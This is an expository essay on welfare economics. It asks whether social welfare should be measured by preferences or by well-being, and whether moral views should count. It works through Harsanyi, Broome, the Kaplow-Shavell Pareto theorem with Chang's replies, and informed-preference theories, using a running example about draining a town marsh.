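# Preferences, Well-Being and Moral Views: What Should Count in Judging Social Welfare

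## What do "preference", "well-being" and "social welfare" mean?

Welfare economics ranks policies and their outcomes as better or worse for a whole group of people. Welfare economists usually start from preferences. They find out, or assume, what each person would rather have, and combine the results into a ranking for the group. Critics object that people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. They also object that some of what economists record as preferences are judgments about right and wrong, which it seems odd to combine with personal tastes, such as a liking for a sea view.

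Both complaints come up in ordinary decisions. Suppose a small town must decide whether a developer may drain a marsh and build a resort on it. Rosa is in favour because the resort would give her a job. Tom is against it because his kitchen window looks out over the marsh. Ingrid lives on the far side of town and never walks by the marsh, but she thinks it would be wrong for the town to destroy such a place for money. A poll would record one resident for the resort and two against. It is not obvious that a judgment of how well the town is doing should count their preferences in the same way. Rosa's job seems to belong in that judgment, and Tom's view of the marsh probably does too. It is much less clear how to treat Ingrid's conviction, since she would neither gain nor lose anything herself.

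### Preference and utility

Economists use "preference" to mean a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that one thing simply is better than another, and comparative because it ranks one option against another, unlike a want. Rosa has a preference if she ranks the town with the resort above the town with the marsh, but not if she only wants a job.

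In everyday speech, people often use the word "preference" more narrowly. Someone who says "I'd prefer to stay in tonight, but I promised my sister" is ranking the options by comfort alone, then overruling that ranking. Philosophers call this a partial preference. A total preference takes in everything the person thinks relevant. Economists usually mean total preferences, because they use preferences to explain and predict what people do, and their predictions would often be wrong if they left out a promise or a moral conviction. In this sense, Ingrid prefers keeping the marsh just as Rosa prefers draining it. Ingrid's moral view is why she ranks the two outcomes as she does.

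A preference is also different from a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, to avoid referring to people's minds. Most economists have not gone that far, but they often infer preferences from choices, as *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) notes. This inference can be wrong, for example when someone who prefers the train takes the bus because they mistakenly believe the train is not running. People can also have preferences about things they don't get to choose, as Ingrid can prefer the marsh even if the council never gives her a vote.

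Economists then attach numbers to rankings. A utility function, in the modern sense, is any rule that gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers:

u(X) > u(Y) if and only if the person prefers X to Y.

This works only for someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them level. They are transitive if, whenever the person ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, they also rank X at least as high as Z. Real people fall short of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Ingrid might likewise be unable to rank the marsh against a new hospital wing.

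Even when the numbers exist, they show only how a person ranks the options. If Rosa's numbers are 1 for the resort and 0 for the marsh, and Tom and Ingrid each have the reverse, the totals are 1 for the resort and 2 for the marsh. But 10 and 0 represent Rosa's ranking just as well, and with those numbers the resort wins by 10 to 2. Adding utilities therefore requires some basis for comparing the size of Rosa's gain with the size of Tom's loss, which rankings don't provide.

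### Well-being and social welfare

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral and aesthetic value, using the example of someone who gives money to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and may benefit other people, but whether giving was good for the donor is still an open question. Similarly, if Ingrid campaigns every evening for a year and saves the marsh, she may have done something admirable, but that doesn't mean her own life has gone better for it.

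Social welfare is an overall judgment of how well a group is doing, drawing on facts about its members. Economists write it as a function:

W = F(u1, u2, ..., un)

Here n is the number of people, u1 is a number for the first person, u2 is a number for the second, and so on, and F is the rule for combining the individual numbers. The utilitarian version of F adds them up. Another version counts a gain to a badly off person for more than an equal gain to someone who is doing well. Economists and philosophers have argued at length about F, but in the marsh example u is the more difficult term.

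The letter stands for "utility", and the philosopher Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use that word for two different things. In the theory of consumer behaviour it means a number that represents a preference ranking. Inside a social welfare function it means the person's good. The first definition doesn't imply that a person with more utility is better off. Broome thinks economists move from one meaning to the other because they tend to assume that a thing is better for a person if and only if the person prefers it, and that using the same word for both encourages this.

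Treating utility as well-being becomes more problematic when utility numbers do more than rank options. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build utility numbers from a person's preferences among gambles. On their scale, the gap between two options can meaningfully be called twice the gap between two others. Many economists came to read these numbers as amounts of well-being. Broome points out that, on this reading, one unit of benefit for certain must be exactly as good for a person as a coin toss between two units and none, so risk to a person's good could never itself be bad for them. He finds that implausible. He also mentions a theoretical defence of the reading, but economists adopted the reading long before anyone had the defence. Kenneth Arrow had already objected in 1951 that one could just as well use the square of the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale and describe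 people as maximising the expected value of its square root. Their behaviour would be the same, so an observer could not tell from it which scale measured welfare.

So the same formula can express different judgments. If u measures preference satisfaction, W depends on how far the townspeople get what they prefer, and Ingrid's ranking counts alongside Rosa's. If u measures well-being, W depends on how their lives go, and Ingrid's number falls only if draining the marsh makes her life worse. Someone who reads u as well-being and lets nothing else into F accepts welfarism, the view that social welfare depends only on the well-being of individuals. A welfarist therefore gives the marsh no weight of its own.

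The least demanding conditions on F are named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under the weak Pareto principle, one option is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. Under the strong Pareto principle, it is enough that at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Neither principle settles the choice between resort and marsh, because Rosa and Tom disagree. But if the developer offers to build the resort on dry ground nearby, and all three residents prefer this to draining the marsh, the new plan is better by the weak principle. If Rosa is indifferent between the two sites because she cares only about the job, the same result requires the strong principle.

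Both principles also have versions stated in terms of well-being. In Broome's version of the strong one, the ranking of outcomes should be increasing in each person's well-being, so raising one person's well-being without lowering anyone else's always makes things better. The well-being versions can disagree with the preference versions. If everyone in a town wanted the marsh drained because they wrongly believed that it spread disease, the preference version would favour draining it, even if that made their lives worse. Much of the case for taking preferences as the measure of social welfare depends on the preference version.

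Pareto principles decide few real cases, because somebody nearly always loses. Governments therefore often use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's total gains with its total losses in money. It measures these by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get or prevent something. Suppose Rosa would pay $300 to get the resort, Tom $200 to keep his view and Ingrid $250 to stop the draining. The analysis then favors keeping the marsh, by $450 to $300, but leaving Ingrid out would make it favor the resort, by $300 to $200.

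Money provides the common unit that bare rankings lack, though a crude one, since $200 is a larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. More fundamentally, Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, observe that analysts who claim to promote welfare this way have to measure welfare by preference satisfaction and take willingness to pay as a sign of preference. They deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Ingrid's $250 illustrates the point about self-interest, since it may be an honest report of what she would give up, yet an analyst can learn very little from it about what the draining would do to her.

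### From pleasure to preference

"Utility" did not always have these two meanings. In the 1780s the English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, which he treated as equivalent. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons made Bentham's idea the basis of a mathematical economics. Palacio-Vera (2025), in *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics*, quotes Jevons's description of people maximising happiness by "purchasing pleasure, as it were, at the lowest cost of pain". Bentham had used the principle of utility both to explain what individuals do and to judge what is right for the community. Jevons limited economics to the individual's own utility and left the community's to ethics. Palacio-Vera thinks economics lost its moral basis as a result, because nothing was ready to replace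 utilitarian ethics.

Pareto changed the meaning of "utility" in the early 1900s. He argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should consider only whether a person ranks one thing above another. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and tried to remove measurable utility from economics altogether, and historians usually take Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939) as the end of the transition. In the same decade, Lionel Robbins argued that no empirical test could show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. He concluded that such comparisons had no place in economic science, but weighing Rosa's gain against Tom's loss requires them.

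In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives two reasons why economists found the new approach attractive. First, it freed them from an outdated psychology in which people pursue only their own pleasure. Second, observers can see what people choose, whereas happiness can be known only through introspection. He adds that economists could now restate their whole theory in terms of preferences without mentioning utility, though this would be less convenient.

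Historians disagree about parts of this story, including its beginning. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* reports Moscati's argument that the modern label "cardinal" may not fit Jevons and his contemporaries. On the classical view, measuring something meant finding its ratio to a unit, which is more demanding than the modern idea of ranking differences. Moscati's argument does not change the account of the later move to preference.

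That move matters a good deal for welfare economics. When Bentham said that something had utility for a person, he meant that it did the person good. An economist after Hicks who says that an option has more utility for Rosa means only that she prefers it. The claim that the option would also be better for her needs a separate argument.

### Two separate questions

People often confuse the question of whether preference satisfaction is the same thing as well-being with the question of whether moral views like Ingrid's count among the preferences that go into a judgment of social welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences helps to explain why. One expects a person's view of her own welfare to be about herself, but the preferences that guide her choices also include her concern for other people, her views on justice and her moral commitments. So an economist who defines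 preferences as whatever guides choice cannot assume that satisfying them makes a person better off, while a definition limited to her own welfare would leave some of her choices unexplained.

According to preference satisfaction theory, a person's well-being consists in having their preferences fulfilled. On rival theories, it consists in mental states such as happiness, or in goods such as health and friendship that benefit people whether or not they prefer them. One can accept preference satisfaction theory and still leave moral views out when adding up social welfare. Harsanyi comes close to this. He defines a person's utility by their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. But in a note he excludes from social utility all external preferences, meaning preferences about what goods and opportunities other people have. Someone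 who followed him at the town council could say that Rosa is better off with the job because she prefers it, and that Tom is worse off without his view for the same reason. They could then leave out Ingrid's opinion about what her neighbours may do with the marsh, at least so far as it is an external preference.

Harsanyi is not sure that a person's preferences about remote matters need to be excluded from that person's own utility, since he expects a sensible person to give them little weight. This creates a difficulty if Ingrid is not sensible in this way and cares a great deal about the marsh. Draining it then lowers her utility, but the loss is left out of the social total. To avoid this, one would have to say that her well-being depends only on her preferences about her own life.

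A councillor could also hold the opposite combination of views. Suppose this councillor thinks that well-being consists in things like health and friendship, and that draining the marsh would therefore do Ingrid no harm. The councillor may still want to include Ingrid's ranking in the sum, believing that a judgment made on the town's behalf should reflect whatever its residents care about, including matters that do not affect their own lives. In this councillor's formula, u stands for preference satisfaction, and the councillor is not a welfarist.

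Other people give the same answer to both questions. An economist who takes every all-things-considered preference at face value answers yes to both, and so must hold that draining the marsh makes Ingrid worse off even if she has moved abroad and never hears of it. A follower of Bentham answers no to both, but would still count Ingrid's distress if the draining upset her, because distress is a pain. Her judgment that the draining is wrong would get no additional weight.

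## Why take preferences as the measure of social welfare?

Economists who read u as preference satisfaction usually give one or more of four reasons: people know best what is good for them, respecting people requires deferring to their choices, a state should not favour one way of life over another, and observers can measure preferences. People often conflate these reasons, but they support different conclusions, and none of them supports counting every preference.

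### Four reasons for deferring to preferences

Rosa knows her debts, how she likes hotel work and what other work she could find. The council knows little of this, and it also has less reason to judge correctly whether the resort job would be good for her, since she is the one who would suffer from a mistake. So if she and the officials disagree about what is good for her, she is more likely to be right. This gives the council a reason to presume that what she prefers is good for her, but she may still be wrong. For example, she may think the resort will pay twice what it really will, while the council may have seen the contract. The argument also gives the council no reason to count Ingrid's view of the marsh, because she may be the best judge of her own good without being the best judge of what should happen to a wetland.

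Harsanyi went further with what he called the principle of preference autonomy. He wrote that, in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". *Individual preferences and social justice* describes this principle as immensely influential in welfare economics, and as disturbing for anyone who thinks that comparisons of welfare need a non-subjective basis. The claim that people know their own good best does not establish the principle, and even fits badly with it, because the claim implies that a person's good is a separate fact that their preferences can match well or badly. Under Harsanyi's principle, there is no such fact. He allows for mistakes by using informed preferences, but the standard is still what the person would want.

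Someone could also admit that Rosa is making a mistake and still think the council should not correct it, because overruling an adult for her own good fails to respect her. The legal scholar Howard Chang applies this idea to groups in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). He argues that when everyone prefers an outcome and officials reject it because they disapprove of people's reasons, the officials are telling people not to pursue their own aims even though nobody objects.

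Respect limits what officials may do to people, but it doesn't give them a way to add up conflicting preferences. Rosa and Tom both deserve respect, and the council still has to disappoint one of them. Chang also quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who points out that officials can leave a preference out of the social sum without telling anyone what is good for them. If the council gives Ingrid's view no weight, it may only be denying that her neighbours owe it to her to see that view fulfilled.

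The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to defend economic efficiency by appealing to respect for choice. As Coleman (2003) recounts in *The Grounds of Welfare*, Posner argued that everyone would consent to a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, so the Pareto rankings express a commitment to autonomy. Coleman replies that legal economists mostly use a weaker test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, and that we cannot infer consent from losers who receive nothing. He adds that a state can be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would benefit one person without harming another, even though people would have refused to enter it. Suppose everyone has nine units of some good except Jones, who has one, and later Jones has a hundred and everyone else has one. Taking units back would harm Jones, so the later state may well be Pareto optimal, but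 the others would hardly have agreed to it.

One argument for measuring welfare by preferences is that it lets the state stay neutral among people with different religions, tastes and ambitions. If officials measured welfare by piety, or by hours spent outdoors, they would be ranking people's ways of life. Using preferences lets each resident set the standard for their own life. The Harvard legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell appeal to a similar idea in *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003). They count anything a person values as part of that person's well-being, because they think an analyst's personal judgment should not determine what matters to other people.

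But a state could also be neutral by giving everyone the same liberties and a fair share of resources, without measuring how satisfied people are. Some preferences are also about how the state should treat other ways of life. If most residents want the town to favour their church, counting that preference like any other tends to make the council less neutral. So neutrality is a better reason for counting what people want for their own lives than for counting everything they prefer.

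The remaining reason is that preferences can be measured. Economists can observe what people choose, and the Pareto rankings let them draw some conclusions from preferences without comparing one person's utility with another's. If a change benefits someone and harms nobody, total utility rises, however one makes those comparisons. Coleman explains that this made claims about total utility verifiable at a time when many philosophers thought unverifiable claims were meaningless. He suspects that the problem of comparing people's utility came from that philosophy and was never a real problem.

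Even if the problem is real, measurability shows only that preferences are convenient data, since something can be easy to observe and not worth promoting. The appeal to measurability also fits poorly with the claim that people know their own good best. That claim is most plausible for informed preferences, but observers see actual choices, including mistaken ones. And once a policy has losers, economists again need a way to compare people's gains and losses. The compensation test does not provide a reliable one, since the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that each of two states can count as an improvement on the other under that test.

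### The symmetric case

Kaplow and Shavell also argue that people who let anything besides individual utilities affect their judgment of a policy must sometimes favour a policy that is worse for everyone.

Their targets are what they call notions of fairness, by which they mean any principle that gives weight to something other than well-being. Examples are corrective justice, which requires wrongdoers to compensate their victims, and retributive justice, which requires punishment to fit the crime. In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (1999), Kaplow and Shavell write a standard of this kind as:

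Z(x) = F(u1(x), u2(x), ..., un(x), x)

Here x is a complete description of a situation. It affects the result through people's utilities and also directly, through the last term. Without the last term, the standard is welfarist. A concern for equality that depends only on how utilities are distributed can be expressed without it, so it is not among their targets.

They begin with a case in which all drivers are equally often injurers and victims, and are alike in every other way. The law could use strict liability, under which injurers always pay, or a negligence rule, under which only careless injurers pay. Some believers in corrective justice think the negligence rule is fairer, because only wrongdoers should have to pay. But since the drivers are alike, a rule that is better for one is better for all. So whenever the fairer rule differs from the rule that is best for well-being, the fairer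 rule is worse for everyone.

Kaplow and Shavell give a numerical example. Each driver's well-being is 100 under the negligence rule and 90 under strict liability, and an analyst adds 5 to the negligence rule for fairness. The negligence rule ranks higher with or without this addition. But if it becomes more expensive to administer and well-being under it falls to 88, the analyst still prefers it, by 93 to 90, although every driver would be better off by 2 under strict liability.

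Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that real policies almost never make everyone better off. They think the symmetric case still matters because several well-known tests of moral principles rely on symmetry. The Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and the choice of principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where people do not know their own position, all require impartiality. Without it, a powerful person could endorse "might makes right" as a general rule.

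But the symmetric case also removes the conflicts of interest that many principles of fairness are meant to settle. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), Chang replies that drivers in this imaginary position could all agree to waive the fairer rule. People could still apply it where some gain and others lose.

### The general theorem

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, drop the assumption of symmetry. They assume that a standard gives every situation x a number, Z(x), with higher numbers for better situations. They also assume that some good, such as money, makes everyone better off when everyone gets more of it, and that Z is continuous in that good, which means that a small enough change in its amount changes Z by as little as one likes.

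Suppose that Z does not depend on utilities alone. Then there must be two states, x and y, that give every person the same utility but that Z ranks differently. If there were no such pair, anyone who knew the utilities could work out the ranking from them. Call the higher-ranked state x, so that Z(x) > Z(y). Now give each person in y a small extra amount e of the good, and call the new state y+e. For every person i:

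ui(y+e) > ui(y) = ui(x)

Everyone is better off in y+e than in x, so by the weak Pareto principle y+e is socially better. But as e shrinks, Z(y+e) gets as close as one likes to Z(y), which is below Z(x) by a fixed amount. So if e is small enough:

Z(y+e) < Z(x)

The standard now ranks x above a state that is better for everyone, which violates the weak Pareto principle. A continuous standard that never does this must depend only on utilities.

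*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2000) gives a version of the argument in words. In a regime called Fair, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In Unfair they do not, but they pay higher fines and public insurance covers the victims, so everyone is as well off as in Fair. Someone who believes in corrective justice will think Fair is better. Now suppose Unfair also saves a penny per person in administration. Everyone would then be better off in Unfair, but if corrective justice has any real weight, a penny should not be enough to reverse the ranking.

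The theorem applies to fairness and to any other value that does not work through people's utilities. Suppose a councillor values the marsh for its own sake, and the town could drain it and use taxes and payments to leave Rosa, Tom and Ingrid exactly as well off as before. The councillor would still want to keep the marsh, even if draining it left each resident a penny better off.

This example assumes that some payment would satisfy Ingrid. If no payment would, draining the marsh can never have unanimous support, and the councillor's standard never conflicts with the Pareto principle in this town. Chang makes the same point about fairness. If at least one person always prefers the fair outcome, and that preference counts towards their utility, the unfair outcome can never be better for everyone. The conflict therefore depends on what people prefer.

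Coleman accuses Kaplow and Shavell of offering tautologies where they need a moral argument. They admit that one of their claims is a tautology, namely that pursuing fairness sometimes reduces overall well-being. This follows directly from their definition of fairness as giving weight to something other than well-being. Their theorem is more than a tautology because it has a stronger conclusion, that pursuing fairness sometimes makes everyone worse off, and its proof requires an assumption of continuity.

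### Does a standard have to be continuous?

The weak Pareto principle does not determine how to rank two states when each person is equally well off in both. A theory could therefore let fairness break exact ties and still satisfy the principle, but adding an assumption of continuity rules this out.

Chang sees no reason to insist on continuity, and points out that some purely welfarist theories violate it. One is the leximin rule, which ranks states by how well off the worst-off person is, and by how well off the next worst-off person is only if there is a tie. Suppose there are two people, and the worse-off person does equally well in two states, but the other does much better in the first. Leximin ranks the first state higher. If both people in the second state then gain a tiny amount, leximin ranks the second higher, however much better the other person would do in the first. The rule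 makes no reference to fairness and satisfies the Pareto principle.

Kaplow and Shavell answer that, without continuity, a saving of a billionth of a cent per person would outweigh any amount of unfairness. If a trillion units of unfairness could outweigh one unit of cost, both continuity and the proof would hold. They see no point in a notion of fairness that only breaks exact ties.

In Chang's theory, however, a tiny saving outweighs unfairness only when everyone benefits and would agree to give up the fairer outcome. If even one person would lose, fairness can still determine the choice. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a change of two pennies in one person's position could determine whether fairness counts. Chang replies that the two pennies separate a policy that harms someone to benefit others from one that harms nobody.

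I think Chang's reply explains why unanimity might matter, but in practice small errors in estimating people's preferences could change the result completely. Woo (2018) agrees that the original continuity assumption is problematic, and rebuilds the theorem on a weaker condition meant to stop a standard from magnifying small errors. Chang had already answered a similar defence of continuity by arguing that the risk of error matters when officials choose policies with imperfect information, but that a standard for ranking outcomes should first identify what would be best if all the facts were known.

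### Fairness that gives way to unanimity

Chang's own proposal builds the Pareto principle into a theory of fairness and gives the principle priority. Everyone has a right to the fairest feasible outcome, but they can waive that right if they all prefer something else. One starts with the fairest option and chooses it unless there are others that everyone prefers. If there are, one picks the fairest of those and repeats the process.

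Suppose Rosa and Tom's town must choose how to compensate accident victims. These numbers are invented:

| Regime | Rank by corrective justice | Rosa's utility | Tom's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts hear every claim | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Courts hear only large claims | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| A public fund pays victims | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Hearing every claim is fairest, but both residents prefer the fund, so Chang's procedure selects the fund. A utilitarian would hear only large claims, because that gives the highest total utility, 9. Fairness therefore affects the outcome even though unanimous preferences override it. Chang's procedure guarantees Rosa at least the 3 she would get under the fairest regime, while the utilitarian's choice would leave her with 2.

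Suppose the town can't afford to hear every claim. Of the two regimes left, hearing only large claims is fairer, and Tom would not give it up for the fund, so the procedure selects it. Removing an option that nobody was going to use has reversed the ranking of the other two. This violates independence, the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Kaplow and Shavell regard independence as a matter of logical consistency and call Chang's rejection of it absurd. They also warn that people might spend money making an option feasible just to change the final choice. Rosa would have a reason to do this, since she gets 4 if the town can afford to hear every claim and 2 if it can't.

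Chang replies that if someone could make an option feasible, it already counts as feasible, so nobody needs to spend the money. More generally, Chang thinks the available alternatives can reasonably matter, because whether people waive a right depends on what they would get by insisting on it.

Kaplow and Shavell press the objection with the example of Bill, the richest person in a society where everyone else is close to starvation. A reform would help everyone else a great deal but cost Bill one cent through a trivial violation of his rights. They say Chang's theory would let Bill block the reform, but would allow it if a third option were added. Chang answers that no reasonable theory of fairness would entitle Bill to keep everyone else starving. This reply addresses Bill's veto but not the reversal caused by adding an option, which also happens in the table, where nobody is starving.

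Another exchange concerns what "welfarism" means. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment also titled *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accept that Kaplow and Shavell's theorem is valid for a society whose members have one fixed set of utility functions. But social choice theorists usually call a theory welfarist only if it uses the same rule F for combining utilities whatever people's utility functions are. A theory could use facts about fairness to choose one F for this town and another for the next, and then look only at utilities within each town. The theorem does not rule this out without further assumptions, such as independence.

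In a reply with the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but say that this does not matter for their purposes. People who think the punishment should fit the crime care about it within a single society, so they are not indifferent between two regimes that give everyone the same utility if punishments fit the crime in only one of them. That seems right about the principles Kaplow and Shavell set out to criticise. But they note that their own definition places no formal limit on F, which could favour tall people or penalise those with objectionable preferences.

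### Preferences or well-being?

The proof treats utilities as numbers attached to people and doesn't depend on what the numbers measure. The theorem therefore concerns the preference version of the Pareto principle if they measure preference satisfaction, and the well-being version if they measure health, happiness or anything else that might make a life go well. Applying it to the well-being version also requires that the extra good in the proof raise everyone's well-being in that sense.

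In their 1999 paper, Kaplow and Shavell note that if people misunderstand how situations affect them, one can apply the argument to those people's actual well-being instead of their mistaken preferences. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, they tell readers who favour a different view of well-being to judge policies solely by well-being as they understand it. Kaplow and Shavell's own broad definition of well-being rests on the separate claim that analysts should not decide what matters to other people.

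The theorem therefore does not support measuring social welfare by preferences rather than by something else, because each side can use it against the other. Suppose one economist measures social welfare by people's health and another by how far people get what they prefer. If utility means preference satisfaction, the health measure does not depend on utilities alone, so given continuity it will sometimes override a unanimous preference. If utility means health, the preference measure will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone less healthy.

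## Does getting what one prefers make one better off?

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem leaves open whether well-being consists in getting what one prefers. According to preference satisfaction theory, it does, but people sometimes get what they prefer and seem no better off, or even worse off.

### An exact statement

The theory makes a stronger claim than the evidential view, on which preferences are only a sign of what is good for a person. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli explains that, on this theory, satisfying a preference makes people better off than they would be in an otherwise identical situation where it went unsatisfied, and a preference is satisfied if the preferred state of affairs occurs. The person need not feel satisfied or even know that it has occurred. If a man wants his wife to be faithful and she has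 an affair, his preference is frustrated even if he never finds out.

Most versions count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Rosa likewise wants the resort only for the job, so she gains nothing if the developer builds it and hires someone else.

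The theory can be applied to a whole life in two ways. The ranking version asks which of the possible lives the person prefers. The adding version looks inside each life and adds up what the person gets and fails to get. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out the simplest form:

value of a life = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

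How a person ranks options is different information from how strongly they desire each one. Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker, Jack, who has decided after much thought that he would rather quit, and has asked a doctor for help. Jack may still crave cigarettes more intensely than he desires to stop, so the intensity of his craving does not reveal which option he prefers. Economists work with rankings, so they are closer to the version of the preference view that uses rankings.

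The main argument for both versions is that a person's good must be connected to what that person cares about. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it must be something the person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. It is hard to see how free opera tickets could benefit Tom if opera will always bore him, even if opera is excellent. Preference satisfaction theory explains why the tickets would not benefit him.

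### False beliefs

Heathwood imagines badly wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so he can't dismiss the desire by saying the pie is only a means to something else. Eating the pie satisfies the desire but makes him ill.

Heathwood thinks the adding version already gives the right answer. Suppose his desire for the pie has a strength of 5, his desire not to feel sick a strength of 9, and his desire to go hiking the next day a strength of 4. If he eats the pie, the total is 5 − 9 − 4 = −8. If he leaves it, the total is −5 + 9 + 4 = 8. Eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him all things considered. To show that it is good in itself, Heathwood uses a similar case about a thirsty man and a polluted river. He compares the man's life with the drink to his life without it, only up to the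 moment before the illness begins, and over that period the life with the drink seems better.

This reply works because it counts desires that the person will have later. If asked today, he will still say he prefers the pie. Anyone who holds the ranking version has to accept that answer or correct it, and most defenders of preference satisfaction correct it.

### From actual to informed preferences

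Harsanyi replaces actual preferences with informed ones. For example, Ron has pneumonia and prefers medicine B to medicine A because he wrongly thinks B is the better treatment. He would prefer A if he knew the medical facts, so Harsanyi counts A as his preference when judging his well-being. Harsanyi also leaves out preferences that are not really the person's own, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day, or a taste someone has talked themselves into because it is fashionable.

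Correct facts are not always enough. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) considers someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. This person may have no false beliefs about pineapple but still doesn't know how it tastes, which is hard to learn from a description. The philosopher Richard Brandt therefore required that people have all the available information and keep it "firmly and vividly in mind".

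James Griffin, who defended a version of the theory himself, pointed out a difficulty with it. He might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he doesn't, so giving him some now would not benefit him. It would satisfy only a preference he would have if he were better educated. Opera tickets were a poor gift for Tom for the same reason, which now counts against a preference theory.

Railton's solution was to ask what the informed Griffin would want for the actual Griffin, given the palate he has. The informed self becomes an adviser, who might recommend a sandwich. But an adviser has to care about the person advised. Heathwood notes that an informed self might feel only contempt for someone so ignorant and wish him ill. Stipulating that the adviser wants only what is good for the person would make the definition circular, because it would define a person's good as whatever someone who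 wanted that person's good would want.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) finds another limit in Railton's formula, which concerns what the informed self would want the actual self to want. It would be unreasonable to want someone to acquire a desire they could not rationally come to have. So the informed self can base its advice only on information it could reliably convey to the actual self, and some of what it knows may be impossible to convey.

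### Can anyone be fully informed?

Suppose Ingrid is choosing between joining a convent and going to sea. To say which life would be better for her, a fully informed adviser would have to know what living each is like. But what a nun's life is like may depend partly on never having lived any other way. An adviser who remembers twenty years as a ship's captain can't experience the convent as Ingrid would. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end, but an adviser with a different temperament might then rank them differently. David Sobel argued along these lines that no one can grasp every life a person might lead from a single point of view, and in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) he concluded that the approach is unworkable.

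Connie Rosati objects that a person who had absorbed all this information might be so changed that Ingrid would see no reason to treat their judgment about her life as authoritative. Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reports that Rosati starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, the same idea that makes preference theories attractive. She also argued that these accounts identify people with their current motives, although someone's ideal of who to become may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such an ideal can itself be one of the person's motives.

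Beaulieu's reply may deal with ideals, but it does not deal with the problem of comparing lives. How much that problem matters depends on the choice. Correcting Ron's mistake about his medicine does not require knowing what every possible life is like. For a choice that would change Ingrid's character, it is much less clear what "fully informed" could mean.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

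In the fable, the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable to describe people who stop wanting what they cannot have. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the same point about people in long-term poverty and women brought up to expect very little, who may not complain about conditions that others would find intolerable.

Suppose Lena lives in a town that does not allow women to train as nurses. Her desire to be a nurse has a strength of 8, and her desire to keep her steady cleaning job has a strength of 3. Only the second is satisfied, so her total on the adding version is 3 − 8 = −5. After some years she stops wanting to be a nurse, and her total rises to 3. On this version she is better off by 8, although her work, her pay and her exclusion from nursing have not changed.

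Some of that gain may be real, since longing for something impossible is painful. The adding version can also count the exclusion as a harm, because Lena's total would have been 11 if she had trained and enjoyed the work, assuming the new job was as steady as the old one. And if the town now lets her train and her old ambition returns, its fulfilment will count in full. But if an official asked Lena today what she wants, she would not ask for a place at the nursing school. Officials who spend money according to present preferences may therefore give the least to people who have learned to expect very little.

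Better information might revive Lena's ambition, in which case counting only informed preferences solves the problem. But she may already know exactly what nurses do and earn, and simply no longer find the job appealing. One could then refuse to count preferences that formed in the wrong way, but Heathwood rejects this kind of test. Writing about desires that advertisers create, he argues that an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective, and that someone who remains pleased with the product has benefited from it. That is easier to accept for a kitchen gadget than for Lena. Yet a test of origins would have to distinguish her from a forty-year-old who gives up hope of playing professional football, which seems merely sensible. The obvious difference is that the town denied Lena a chance it owed her, but that is a judgment about what people should have, and one cannot derive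 it from her preferences.

### Remote preferences

In a well-known example of Derek Parfit's, someone meets a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and when the stranger is later cured, the sympathetic person never hears of it. The preference has been satisfied, so the theory, exactly as stated, implies that the sympathetic person's life has gone better. Parfit found that implausible. Heathwood, who defends the simple theory against most other objections, wrote in 2005 that it is probably false because of cases like this one.

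More information would make no difference here, because the sympathetic person is not mistaken about anything and would presumably want the cure just as much knowing every medical fact. The problem seems to be that the preference is about someone else's life.

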